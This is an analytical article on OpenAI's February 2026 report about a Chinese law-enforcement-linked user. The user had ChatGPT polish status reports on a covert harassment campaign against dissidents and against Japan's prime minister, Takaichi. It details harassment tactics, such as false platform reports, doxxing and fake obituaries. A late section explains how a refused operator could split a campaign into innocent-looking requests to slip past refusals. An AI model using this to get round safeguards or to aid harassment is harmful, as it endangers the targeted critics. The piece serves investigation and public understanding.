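# How ChatGPT work reports by a user linked to Chinese law enforcement exposed a covert operation

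## What did OpenAI find, and who was involved?

In February 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it had banned a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement. The user had been asking ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports on a covert campaign against critics of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in China and abroad. In October 2025 the same user had asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT had refused. OpenAI's investigators searched the public internet for the activity described in the status reports and found posts, fake accounts and a website that matched.

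Almost all of this account comes from one source, OpenAI's 35-page report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), whose last ten pages cover the case. OpenAI describes the user as "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement" and gives no name, rank, employer or city. In one status report, the user counted 300 operators (people who run fake accounts or carry out other tasks in such a campaign) in their own province, so the user probably worked at the provincial level.

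Some journalists were more specific about the user's position than OpenAI was. Lyngaas's CNN story, *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, calls the user an official, and the summary line above CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* attributes the uploads to a whole agency. Either could be right, but OpenAI's wording would also fit a contractor. Contractors do seem to take on such work. In a public talk that OpenAI (2026) hosted in June, its investigators described a separate Chinese operation that they tied to a private technology company, which was probably working for provincial government bodies.

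As CyberScoop pointed out, there is evidence of only one ChatGPT account. The figures in the news coverage, hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, therefore come mostly from this one user's description of the campaign, which OpenAI could check only in part.

### Influence operations, repression and open sources

The user called the work "cyber special operations" (网络特战). OpenAI classifies it as a covert influence operation, a term it defines in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who hide who they are or what they want.

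The deception usually lies more in who is speaking than in what they say. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, explained this at the June talk with the example of a Russian troll farm, where a couple of hundred people in a room in St. Petersburg ran social media accounts as if they were Americans. Most of their posts were opinions, such as a preference for one candidate over another, and were neither false nor hateful. An actual American could have posted the same words without doing anything wrong. The harm came from people abroad faking a local consensus. A chatbot receives much the same text whether the request for such a post comes from an American or a troll farm, which is why OpenAI employs people to look at the behavior around it.

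The cyber special operations don't fit neatly within OpenAI's definition, because much of the work aimed to silence particular people rather than persuade an audience. When the targets live outside China, this is usually called transnational repression, meaning a government's harassment or coercion of its critics in other countries. As an example, OpenAI cites a 2023 case in which the US Department of Justice charged 34 officers of China's national police, alleging that they had used fake accounts to harass critics of the CCP, broken into livestreams and published a dissident's private details. Nimmo placed the new case in the same category when he briefed reporters before the February 2026 report came out. "It's not just digital," he said, according to Lyngaas. "It's not just about trolling. It's industrialized."

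Open-source investigation is research that uses only material anyone can get, such as posts, account creation dates and news reports. It is unrelated to open-source software. In this case the investigators started from a specific claim by the user, for instance that the operation had launched a certain hashtag. They searched for that hashtag on several platforms, noted when the accounts using it had first appeared and how many people had viewed the posts, and compared the results with what the user had written. Outsiders can repeat the search for as long as the posts stay up, but only OpenAI can check the results against the user's prompts, because the company has published only summaries of them.

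### The threat reports and the people who write them

OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models since February 2024. Nimmo says the reports exist because many people were speculating in early 2024 about how criminals and governments might use AI, but there was hardly any information about how they were using it. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). By June 2026 the total was 61 operations, according to the host of the company's talk. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign.

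The case of the Chinese user is the last of seven in the February 2026 report. The others include two scams that OpenAI traces to Cambodia and a cluster of accounts that wrote social media posts for Rybar, a pro-Russian media network. The investigators describe the cases under recurring headings: actor, behavior, completions (what the model produced) and impact. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) mentions the case again because another group of users, also in China, had asked ChatGPT for insults against one of the same targets, the dissident Li Ying.

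Nimmo works on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team. He joined the company in the month the reports began, according to a Washington Post profile that the Sun Journal reprinted. Before that, he co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, ran investigations at the research firm Graphika and led global threat intelligence at Meta. In 2019 he was the first researcher to identify a network of fake Chinese accounts that hid its political posts among pictures of food and mountains. He named it Spamouflage, from "spam" and "camouflage", and it also appears in this case. His colleague Albert Zhang, who focuses on misuse from China, came from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

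Nimmo describes his team as a second line of defense. Other staff train the models to refuse plainly dangerous requests, and his team looks for abuse that gets past them. It has specialists in child safety, scams, terrorism and violence as well as influence operations. In this case, the model itself refused to help with the plan against Takaichi, but human investigators had to work out what the status reports were. OpenAI does not say what first drew the investigators' attention to the account.

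OpenAI also has a stake in how people read its reports. It decides which cases to publish, and at the June talk one of its speakers described a "battle between democratic AI versus authoritarian AI", with OpenAI on the democratic side. A story in which ChatGPT refuses to help smear a Japanese leader, and a Chinese operation goes ahead without it, fits that message well. I don't think this is a reason to disbelieve OpenAI, but it makes the parts of the case that can be checked more valuable than the rest.

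OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. It lists the countries it serves in *ChatGPT Supported Countries* and warns that it may block or suspend accounts used anywhere else. People get around this with a VPN, which routes a connection through another country, and OpenAI describes a different set of accounts, probably Chinese, that used one. It does not say how this user connected, or why someone would give sensitive police paperwork to an American company when, by the user's own account, colleagues had Chinese models running on their own machines. Speaking generally at the June talk, Nimmo said that operators took up chatbots to fix their clumsy language without considering that each new platform brings another team of investigators.

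### The order of events

The publication date below comes from the announcement, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), and the other dates from the full report.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-October 2025 | The user asks ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Takaichi. The model refuses, and the user stops writing for a while. |
| Late October 2025 | Posts with a hashtag against Takaichi begin to appear on several platforms. |
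| End of October 2025 | The user asks ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which has apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. |
| 28–30 November 2025 | Investigators note view counts and check which of the targets' accounts are still active. |
| 25 February 2026 | OpenAI publishes the case. |

The status report came about two weeks after the refusal, a little less than the "few weeks" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*. OpenAI dates only these two of the user's requests. The other status reports could come from any time before the ban, and some describe much earlier activity. One describes a fake obituary for a living dissident, and the matching posts date from August 2023.

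OpenAI does not give the date of the ban, which must fall between the end of October, when the user was still active, and 25 February. The late November checks suggest that investigators had access to the user's conversations by then, but OpenAI does not say whether they closed the account at once or watched it first.

### What the press got wrong

The user asked ChatGPT to edit and polish recurring work reports, at least one of them monthly, and Axios described the use the same way. A comparison to a diary caught on, though the word doesn't appear in OpenAI's written account of the case. Lyngaas wrote that the official had used ChatGPT "like a diary" and credited OpenAI with the information. NDTV turned this into a "personal diary" and a lesson about trusting chatbots with secrets.

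Status reports like these may be less reliable than a diary, because they presumably go to a superior and whoever writes them has some reason to make the unit look busy and successful.

OpenAI found no sign that ChatGPT wrote the propaganda. The posts and images its investigators located did not appear to come from its models. The user mentioned tests of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer seeing how they are used. In the Rybar case, described in the same report, a user had ChatGPT write seven posts from one prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, word for word, under six different accounts. They report no such matches for the Chinese user, whose known use of ChatGPT consisted of editing reports and one failed attempt at planning.

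Some outlets went further and mistakenly reported a hacking case, as in HEAL Security's *OpenAI Confirms that Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT to Launch Cyberattacks* and VPNCentral's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations*. The case concerns influence and harassment. The phrase "cyber special operations" probably contributed to the mistake. Earlier news that Chinese hackers had used another American company's model for heavily automated attacks, which CyberScoop recalls in its own story, perhaps contributed too. CyberScoop also notes that OpenAI's report contains no instance of anyone using ChatGPT directly for offensive hacking. An OpenAI official told reporters they knew of no automated attacks carried out with ChatGPT, though several investigations were still open. Hacking comes up once, when the user lists breaking into dissidents' livestreams among the operation's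 tactics, but OpenAI describes no request for ChatGPT's help with that.

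## What did the user's reports say about the operation?

The status reports described a standing organization with its own staff, software and monthly paperwork. According to the user, 300 operators in one province worked on Chinese and foreign platforms, and other provinces had equivalent teams. OpenAI inferred that the operation involved at least hundreds of people across China. The total could exceed 9,000 if each of mainland China's 31 province-level governments had a team of 300. But that figure is only a guess at the upper end, because OpenAI does not mention the user giving the number of provinces involved or the size of any other team.

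The user claimed that the operation used thousands of accounts, many of them fake or under its direction, on domestic networks such as Weibo and WeChat and on over 300 "foreign" platforms. There are far fewer than 300 well-known social networks, so the count presumably includes many small forums and blog hosts. OpenAI's own summary refers more cautiously to "scores of platforms".

The user reported millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones, a ratio of at least ten to one and perhaps hundreds to one. By that count, most of the posts were meant for people in China, although news coverage focused on dissidents overseas and the plan against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's matches come almost entirely from foreign sites and include very little of this domestic work.

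### Over 100 tactics

In the status reports, the user referred to more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. These fell under broad themes, such as manipulating narratives, amplifying or suppressing content, attacking critics' legitimacy, exerting social and psychological pressure, and exploiting the platforms. OpenAI gives about a dozen examples. Some are simple, such as flooding a conversation with irrelevant comments or trolling a dissident's posts, which makes the total a little less impressive. The user also mentioned nastier tactics, including stirring up quarrels within dissident communities, targeting dissidents' mental health and going after their families.

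Many of the tactics used the platforms' rules against the critics. Social networks let anyone report a post that breaks the rules, and automated systems handle many of these reports. The user claimed that operators falsely reported dissidents for violations, sometimes with fake evidence, and suggested that this evidence once included AI-generated "screenshots". If the tactic works, the platform punishes the dissident, even if no reader believes the accusation. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, calls this "the weaponization of platform governance" in OpenAI's newsletter *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* (2026), published the same day as the threat report.

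Some updates discussed infiltrating Western platforms. OpenAI does not mention any claim that operators had succeeded, but it notes that US prosecutors, in their 2023 case against Chinese police officers, alleged that the officers had recruited a security engineer from a Western communications company.

### Pressure offline

The user repeatedly stressed the importance of combining online and offline work, especially against critics inside China. Unlike an anonymous troll, who can only insult a critic, a police force can identify the critic and go to their home. In one case, the user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. In another, the user described how officers might make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord, or put up posters about the suspect in their home town. OpenAI's use of "might" means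 this second case describes a method, not an event. Baker omits the word and lists "pressure applied to employers or landlords" next to the arrests.

Offline work could also supply material for the online campaign. The user mentioned plain-clothes officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as if the posters were authentic. Viewers would presumably have taken them as a sign of local anger. The tactic could also work on a critic living abroad whose relatives had stayed in China, though OpenAI does not say where this critic lived.

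The user wrote that operators had posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. OpenAI does not say whether they did this in person, by phone or online. CyberScoop says such impersonation happened "in some cases", but OpenAI describes only one.

The user quoted a Chinese security official, who said that operators had forged US county court documents and presented them to a social media platform in the hope of a takedown. The official said they had not carried the attempt through, but that it showed potential. The claim is third-hand, and OpenAI names neither the court nor the platform.

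### DeepSeek, Qwen and YOLO

The user also described AI as a regular part of the work. The operation used it for monitoring, profiling, translation, and creating content and internal documents, and relied mainly on open-weight models running on its own machines. In one monthly report, the user named three models and claimed that teams in the province had experimented with them.

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained the model largely by trial and error, with rewards for things like correct answers to mathematics problems. The company also released smaller versions that need less computing power.

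Qwen2.5 is a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) lists seven open-weight sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and says the models have improved at handling long texts and data in tables. A police unit could use either model to translate posts, summarize a critic's statements or write comments.

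YOLOv8 works with pictures and video. Ultralytics, which is not a Chinese company, released it in January 2023. According to *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023), it can detect objects, trace their outlines, track them, classify images and estimate people's poses. OpenAI does not say what the teams wanted it for. They could have wanted it to sort images in the posts they monitored, or to go through the large amount of ordinary camera footage that police have.

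A police unit has good reasons to run models locally. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, points out that a covert operation that depends on another company's servers risks discovery, and that the company can cut it off at any time. Olejnik also tested whether small local models could do the writing. Four of them, including a successor to Qwen2.5, played eight political characters in 180 Reddit discussions and produced 11,520 replies. The models stayed in character well enough for Olejnik to conclude that small groups with ordinary hardware could fully automate propaganda. However, a language model did the grading, and Olejnik did not measure whether the replies would persuade anyone.

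Chinese government offices give data security as a reason. China Daily's *Ordos data bureau deploys DeepSeek-R1 model* (2025) describes a city bureau that put the model on the government's own network, so that staff could use it without uploading anything to the internet. One of its functions there was correcting errors in documents. The police in Chengdu connected DeepSeek to their data centers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek*. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found that most police applications were still pilots and that officers mostly used the model for drafting documents. (The book they cite for the point about drafting dates from 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 existed, so it is weak evidence.)

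Chinese offices had already begun using local models for the same task the user brought to ChatGPT. The province's experiments may not have gotten far, or the user may have preferred ChatGPT's writing.

The experiments with the three models remain unconfirmed, so the evidence is weaker than Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, suggested. He told Lyngaas that OpenAI's report "clearly demonstrates" how China uses AI in information operations. OpenAI did find some anti-Takaichi cartoons labeled as AI-generated, and its earlier reports had exposed users from China who wanted open-weight models for monitoring social media and writing phishing emails.

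### Followers, takedowns and 50,000 posts

The user claimed that the harassment worked. Some status reports mentioned dissidents who had lost followers, become less active or given up, and others credited the operation with getting accounts restricted or taken down. OpenAI writes that these claims "should not be taken lightly", given the physical and psychological harassment the user described. But three of the accounts the user named as targets were still active at the end of November 2025, although X had restricted one of them.

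The only figures for the posts come from one update, in which the user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of these had received over 300 shares or comments. That is less than 0.3% of the posts. The posts were also spread thinly, with roughly 250 per platform on average.

This is a poor result, but most posts by ordinary people never get 300 shares or comments either. As OpenAI summarizes it, the update doesn't show whether the other posts typically drew ten comments or none, or who did the sharing. An operation with thousands of accounts can share its own posts. Most of the posts that OpenAI's investigators found on their own got no response from real people, and many had so few views that probably no real person saw them.

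A lack of followers may explain much of this, since a newly created fake account has none. In the Rybar case, the most-viewed of the six matching posts on X had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Both posts came from the same prompt, so OpenAI thinks the accounts' follower counts probably explain the gap in views.

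### Does capacity matter more than reach?

In the newsletter, Baker acknowledges that "engagement was limited" but proposes to judge the operation by its "institutional capacity" rather than by how widely its posts spread, a common measure for influence operations. By "institutional capacity", Baker means the provincial teams, the hundreds of operators, the thousands of accounts and their apparently permanent place in police work.

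Baker's colleague Nimmo created the best-known scale based on spread. His paper *The Breakout Scale*, published in 2020 by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, sorts influence operations into six categories.

| Category | How far the operation gets |
| --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
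| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Nimmo designed the scale for researchers who must compare operations quickly without reliable information about the organizers' goals, so it relies on what outsiders can observe. OpenAI put the Rybar operation at the top end of Category Three. It did not rate the Chinese operation or explain why.

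The operation would have been hard to rate. The posts against Takaichi appeared on several platforms but reached almost nobody, which suggests Category Two at most. However, Category Six, the top of the scale, includes operations that trigger a concrete action, and a platform's decision to suspend a dissident after a wave of false reports could count as one.

Other researchers have run into the same difficulty. According to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, *The Breakout Scale* suits operations that need to go viral but works less well for those that don't. The paper quotes Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude. In April 2025 the company reported a network of fake personas that promoted political views for paying clients, and called for additional ways to evaluate operations that work by building relationships. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding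 disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compares six frameworks and finds that Nimmo's gives more weight to reach than to harm. None of the six has a clear method for measuring psychological effects, which are a major aim of harassment.

Baker has a point about harassment. When operators send abuse to a dissident, only that person has to see it, so the number of likes is irrelevant, as it is to an arrest or to posters outside a family's home.

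The number of operators doesn't measure harm either, since 300 operators are only an input. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous way to assess digital influence is to look for a change in behavior, compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. Reach doesn't show such a change. A better test would compare the targeted dissidents with similar ones whom the operation left alone, to see whether the targets posted less or quit more often. The user's claims about lost followers and abandoned accounts at least concern the right kind of effect, but dissidents can lose followers for many reasons.

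Capacity is also much harder to check, because outsiders can see how many views a public video has but can't count the operators. And if capacity is the measure, poor results are no longer evidence that the operation is weak. Someone in the unit evidently did care about engagement, because the user recorded how many posts had passed 300 shares or comments. Engagement is a sensible measure for a campaign meant to turn the public against a politician, since posts that nobody sees can't change anyone's mind.

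The operation's capacity is more useful for judging what it might do next. If the user's description is right, its permanent staff can switch to a new target at short notice, and one failed campaign will not end the operation.

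## What happened after ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister?

The campaign went ahead anyway. About two weeks after the refusal, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on it. The report named a hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators found on several platforms, attached to cartoons and videos that almost nobody had seen. OpenAI traces this campaign further than any other in the status reports, from the first plan to the view counts.

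### Takaichi and Inner Mongolia

Sanae Takaichi, a conservative politician, won the leadership of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party on 4 October 2025 and became the country's first female prime minister on 21 October. The user made the request in mid-October, between the two dates.

According to OpenAI, the request came after the prime minister publicly criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China with a large Mongolian minority. The CCP has expanded Mandarin-only schooling in parts of the region, which critics see as part of an assimilation campaign (Khabarhub, *Digital shadows over Tokyo*, 2026).

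Before she led the party, Takaichi headed a group of Japanese members of parliament who support Mongolians in the region, which many of them call Southern Mongolia. In a message to a conference in Japan's parliament building on 1 October, she wrote of her "deep indignation" that "oppression by the Chinese Communist Party continues in Southern Mongolia". The exile group SMHRIC (2025) translated the message in full. A second conference heard it on 9 October, a few days before the user turned to ChatGPT. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry replied that using human rights to vilify China was "doomed to fail". OpenAI does not quote the criticism it refers to, but this message is the most likely candidate.

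### The plan and the status report

The user already had a six-element outline and wanted ChatGPT to help turn it into a campaign. Five of the six reappeared in the status report at the end of October.

| Theme | What the user proposed | In the status report? | Public examples OpenAI describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative comments | Post and amplify them | Yes | Cartoons mocking Takaichi |
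| Immigration | Criticize her stance, and send politicians complaints from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents | Yes | None |
| Cost of living | Create online pressure with fake accounts and local internet users | Yes | None |
| Far right | Accuse her of far-right leanings | Yes | A doctored picture of her with a nationalist leader |
| US tariffs | Stir up anger at the United States, to distract from relations with China | Yes | A meme about American beef |
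| Inner Mongolia | Spread positive comments about conditions there | No | None |

The missing theme, Inner Mongolia, was the one that had apparently provoked the campaign. Journalists were still asking Takaichi about it after she met China's president, Xi Jinping, on 31 October, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae regarding the Japan-China Summit Meeting*. The operators may have realized that praise for Inner Mongolia would look like Chinese propaganda in a campaign meant to look Japanese, or they may have posted it and left it out of the report.

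According to the status report, the operation had also asked Japanese influencers for support. OpenAI gives no names and does not say whether anyone agreed.

Some news stories did not clearly separate the plan from what happened. The Washington Examiner's *China’s all-out campaign against Japan includes AI warfare, blacklists, and WWII grievances* (2026) lists the fake emails among actions the Chinese side reportedly took, but in OpenAI's account they are only a suggestion in the plan that ChatGPT refused to work on. Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026) describes the official as asking ChatGPT itself to post and spread the comments, but the user wanted help with a plan for other people to carry out.

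### Searching for a strange phrase

According to the status report, the operation had launched a set of hashtags. OpenAI names one, #右翼共生者, which it translates as "right-wing symbiont". The investigators found a small number of posts using it on X, the blog host Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. The posts began in late October 2025, which fits the date of the status report.

They then looked at the content posted with the hashtag. On Blogspot, an account registered that same month had posted an image of Takaichi edited into a photograph with Mitsuhiro Kimura, leader of the Japanese nationalist group Issuikai. In the caption, the account accused her of meeting him secretly. The same account posted a meme about tariffs, with a Chinese title about American beef having "swallowed half of Japan's market" and a Japanese caption about Australia seizing the opportunity.

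A Pixiv account posted five cartoons and labeled four as AI-generated. All its posts dated from 27 October. Someone created a YouTube channel the same day and uploaded a video of Takaichi with the English title "Right-wing Symbiotes". Across the platforms, the accounts' creation dates clustered around late October.

In November the investigators found a second hashtag, #右翼の共生者. It means the same as the first but adds の, a particle that links nouns, roughly like "of". OpenAI calls this version more idiomatic Japanese. The first version's five characters are also normal in Chinese, which often joins nouns without a particle, so the phrase may have come straight from a Chinese draft.

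The second hashtag does not appear in OpenAI's summary of the status report, but the investigators connected it to the operation because the accounts using it posted the same memes and the YouTube channel had used both versions. The channel uploaded its video again on 6 November under the first hashtag, and a third time on 18 November under the second. OpenAI concludes that the same operators had updated their hashtag. If so, the switch was incomplete, because on 19 November an X account that had previously insulted Chinese dissidents was still using the old one.

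An odd phrase like this is much easier to trace than a normal one. A search for #右翼共生者 returned only a handful of posts, few enough for one person to read, while a search for Takaichi's name in late 2025 would have returned an enormous number, many of them from Japanese people who sincerely think she is too far to the right. Two strangers are also unlikely to invent the same awkward phrase in the same week, so posts that share it probably have a common source.

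In November, Takaichi suggested that Japan could offer military help if China attacked Taiwan. Some of the accounts that OpenAI had found began to criticize her for it in English, but by then many other accounts were doing the same. The newspaper Yomiuri found that critical posts about Japan surged after roughly six days of quiet, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media*. Almost any pro-Beijing account could have attacked Takaichi over Taiwan, so the hashtag became more useful because it helped to distinguish this operation from the rest.

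The search misses everything posted without the phrase. This may be why OpenAI shows no public example for immigration or the cost of living, though its newsletter mentions posts meant to inflame debates about "immigration and economic strain".

### At most four views

By 28 November, no version of the YouTube video had more than four views, and some of those could have been the investigators' own. The posts on X and Pixiv typically had no likes, shares or comments. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views.

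These numbers come only from the accounts that remained. By the user's count, the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. The removed accounts may have been the more active ones, since activity helps get a fake account noticed. They could have reached more people than the remaining accounts did, but they had only a few days to do it. OpenAI accepts that its evidence is probably incomplete and still concludes that the campaign had little impact.

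Takaichi won a landslide in the general election of 8 February 2026. Other networks linked to China had attacked her in the meantime. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favors a hard line on US adversaries, described one network of about 330 accounts in *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026). Around the time of the election, 35 of the network's X accounts and nine of its Tumblr channels portrayed Takaichi as corrupt and militaristic. A post that called her a cult member got two likes and just over 1,000 views, according to a Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld. According to Asia Business Daily's *Over 400 China-Linked Accounts Conducted Online Operations Criticizing Takaichi During Japan's Election*, the newspaper Nikkei counted about 400 accounts that criticized her during the campaign and also found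 that they had limited impact.

FDD thinks its network is probably part of Spamouflage, the long-running Chinese network that Nimmo named. The "symbiont" hashtag doesn't appear in either set of findings, so there is no public evidence that the people who ran the October campaign also ran the activity described in them. The Chinese embassy in Washington called FDD's analysis "groundless" and said China opposes fake accounts.

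### The reaction in Japan

The Nikkei, OpenAI and FDD findings all came out within about a week in late February 2026, and Japanese officials mostly responded to the general problem. A spokesperson for Takaichi told Reuters that her office knew of suspicious foreign accounts posting about Japan's elections, called them a threat to national security and said that "countermeasures must be urgently prioritized". On 27 February, two days after OpenAI published its report, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, the government's main spokesman, said the situation "threatens the very foundations of democracy", the Washington Examiner reported. Takaichi's spokesperson had used almost the same words, so this was probably a prepared line. The language is strong for a response to videos with four views, but the officials were also talking about election interference.

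On the same day, the ruling party approved plans for a stronger intelligence bureau and a compulsory register of people who act for foreign governments. OpenAI's report may have helped the case for these plans, but it can't have caused them, because a party does not draft such plans in two days.

The plans have moved slowly since. On 28 September, Takaichi opened the first meeting of an expert panel on intelligence and listed disinformation meant to steer public opinion among the threats to Japan, according to the Taiwanese news report *為防止外國勢力介選！ 日本昨開專家會議擬強化反制措施* (詹, 2026). The government was considering new laws against spying, with criminal penalties, and measures against foreign influence operations. In late October it proposed the foreign agent register, which would carry penalties, and said a bill could follow in 2027, according to *Japan proposes ‘foreign agent’ registry to counter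 interference from abroad* (NV, 2026).

A register could apply to the Japanese influencers whom the operation claimed to have approached, if any of them knowingly worked for it, but it would do nothing about anonymous operators in a Chinese province. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Cognitive Warfare Targets Japan’s Security Normalization* names the planned intelligence agency as one focus of a Chinese information campaign, along with Takaichi's plans for missiles and a larger defense budget.

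### Did the refusal achieve anything?

The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning but doesn't seem to have achieved much else. Posts on the themes the user had proposed appeared within about two weeks. The user already had the ideas and colleagues to carry them out, so ChatGPT could have offered little more than a tidier plan. The platforms seem to have hurt the campaign far more by removing its accounts than the refusal did.

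The operation could also turn to other models. Axios reports, citing OpenAI, that the campaign probably went ahead with Chinese models running on the operation's own machines, although OpenAI wrote only that it seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. In October 2025, the month of the refusal, OpenAI noted that it was increasingly finding groups that seemed to use several AI models. One group, probably Russian, had used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

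The refusal also depended on how candid the user was. The request named a target and included fake email accounts, so its purpose was obvious. Had the user asked for five short comments complaining about American tariffs, ChatGPT would probably have written them, because plenty of people have honest reasons to ask for that. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports that a different group of users, probably also in China, used OpenAI's models to produce short comments and cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy. An operator who has been refused can split the next campaign into smaller requests that look innocent.

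Refusals are still useful because not everyone who wants to run a smear campaign has the resources of a provincial police force. A refusal is a bigger obstacle for someone working alone, without staff or the skill to set up a local model. In this case, the refusal may also have made the campaign slightly easier to spot. ChatGPT writes good Japanese and might well have corrected the hashtag before anyone posted it. The corrected phrase would still have been rare, but a little less conspicuous.

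### Should ChatGPT have edited the status report?

OpenAI mentions no refusal of any editing request, so ChatGPT apparently polished the report on a campaign it had declined to help plan. OpenAI's newsletter says that the campaign "continued without our tool", which is true of the planning and, as far as anyone knows, of the posts, but not of the report.

There is a good case that ChatGPT should have refused to edit the status reports too. They described deception and the harassment of real people, and the user was evidently involved. Clear reports help an operation like this, because a superior who reads them may agree to pay for more staff, and officials in another province can learn which tactics worked. A human editor who had turned down the plan would probably also refuse to edit the reports on how it went.

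However, the help was minor, because the operation had plenty of people who could write Chinese, and a local model can also correct a document. Other people may have good reasons to submit the same text, such as a journalist translating a leaked report or a lawyer preparing a dissident's asylum claim. A chatbot that refused every document about a covert operation would be unable to help people trying to expose one. It may be unable to tell them apart from the operator, especially if it sees only the document. OpenAI does not say whether ChatGPT could see the earlier refusal when the user came back.

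Refusing to edit a report would not have kept it from OpenAI, because the user had to paste it in before the model could refuse. A refusal could have cost OpenAI only the later reports. The public knows about the operation only because the user kept bringing reports to ChatGPT, which is another argument against refusing, but this user had already come back after one refusal. It would also be uncomfortable for a company to keep helping people like this so that it can keep reading what they write, and OpenAI does not claim to have done so.

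A model that sees only the status report should probably edit it, because improving its wording does much less harm than turning away journalists and lawyers. Investigators who can see the user's whole account can decide better. They had both the plan and the status report, and OpenAI banned the user.

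## How did investigators check the reports of attacks on dissidents?

As with the hashtag against Takaichi, OpenAI's investigators needed a detail they could search for, such as an unusual name or a list of victims. They found public traces that at least partly fit six of the user's claims about attacks on dissidents. They found no match for other claims, in many cases because the attack would have left no public trace.

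| Target | What the user claimed | What is public | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 20 dissidents | A website published their personal details | A site with the name the user gave in its logo | Who built it |
| Jie Lijian | Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos | A news report about such posts, and an X account that posted an obituary | Who ran the account |
| Hui Bo, on X | False reports got his account restricted, and dozens of fakes copied it | A restricted account and many imitators | The false reports, and X's reason for the restriction |
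| Hui Bo and others, on Bluesky | Fake accounts took dissidents' names before they could join | Five "Hui Bo" accounts from a single day, and smaller batches for two others | Who created them |
| Wang Dan and two others | False stories tied all three to a sex scandal | Lurid posts that name all three | Who wrote them |
| Li Ying and Safeguard Defenders | Operators harassed them | Nine hostile replies from an account that later used the anti-Takaichi hashtag | Who ran the account |
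| @xu96175836 | Over 50 fake accounts harassed it | No match | Private messages, false reports and the hostile comments |

OpenAI does not say how many claims it tried to check, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the six matches. It usually says only that the public activity "closely resembles" what the user described, which leaves open who was behind it.

### A website called an exhibition hall

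In one prompt, the user claimed that teams had created a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents (doxxing) to put psychological pressure on them. The user described the site as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". In May 2024, OpenAI had exposed a website with exactly those words in its logo and linked it to Spamouflage.

The name presumably mocks the dissidents as traitors on display. Two groups are unlikely to have independently picked the name for a website about dissidents, so the user almost certainly meant this site.

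It is less certain that the user's own colleagues built the site. The user credited "cyber special operations" teams in general, and those could have been in any province. OpenAI also doesn't say when the user wrote the prompt. If it was after May 2024, the site was already public knowledge, and someone who wanted to impress a superior could have claimed credit for it.

### Obituaries for a living man

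Jie Lijian is a Chinese human rights activist in the United States. According to the user, operators made a fake obituary for him and photos of a gravestone, then posted them in bulk.

The investigators found an October 2023 report by the Chinese service of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. It described false claims of Jie's death that had spread on the Chinese internet that August. According to OpenAI's quotation from it, the posts included fake obituaries, memorial photographs, mourning halls and gravestones. They also found an account on X whose name translates as "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee", which had posted an obituary on 24 August 2023.

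That account dated from July, the month before. A real mourner fooled by the rumor would have had no reason to set up a funeral committee before the rumor spread, so the date suggests preparation, though this isn't certain because X lets people rename their accounts. The account last posted in April 2024.

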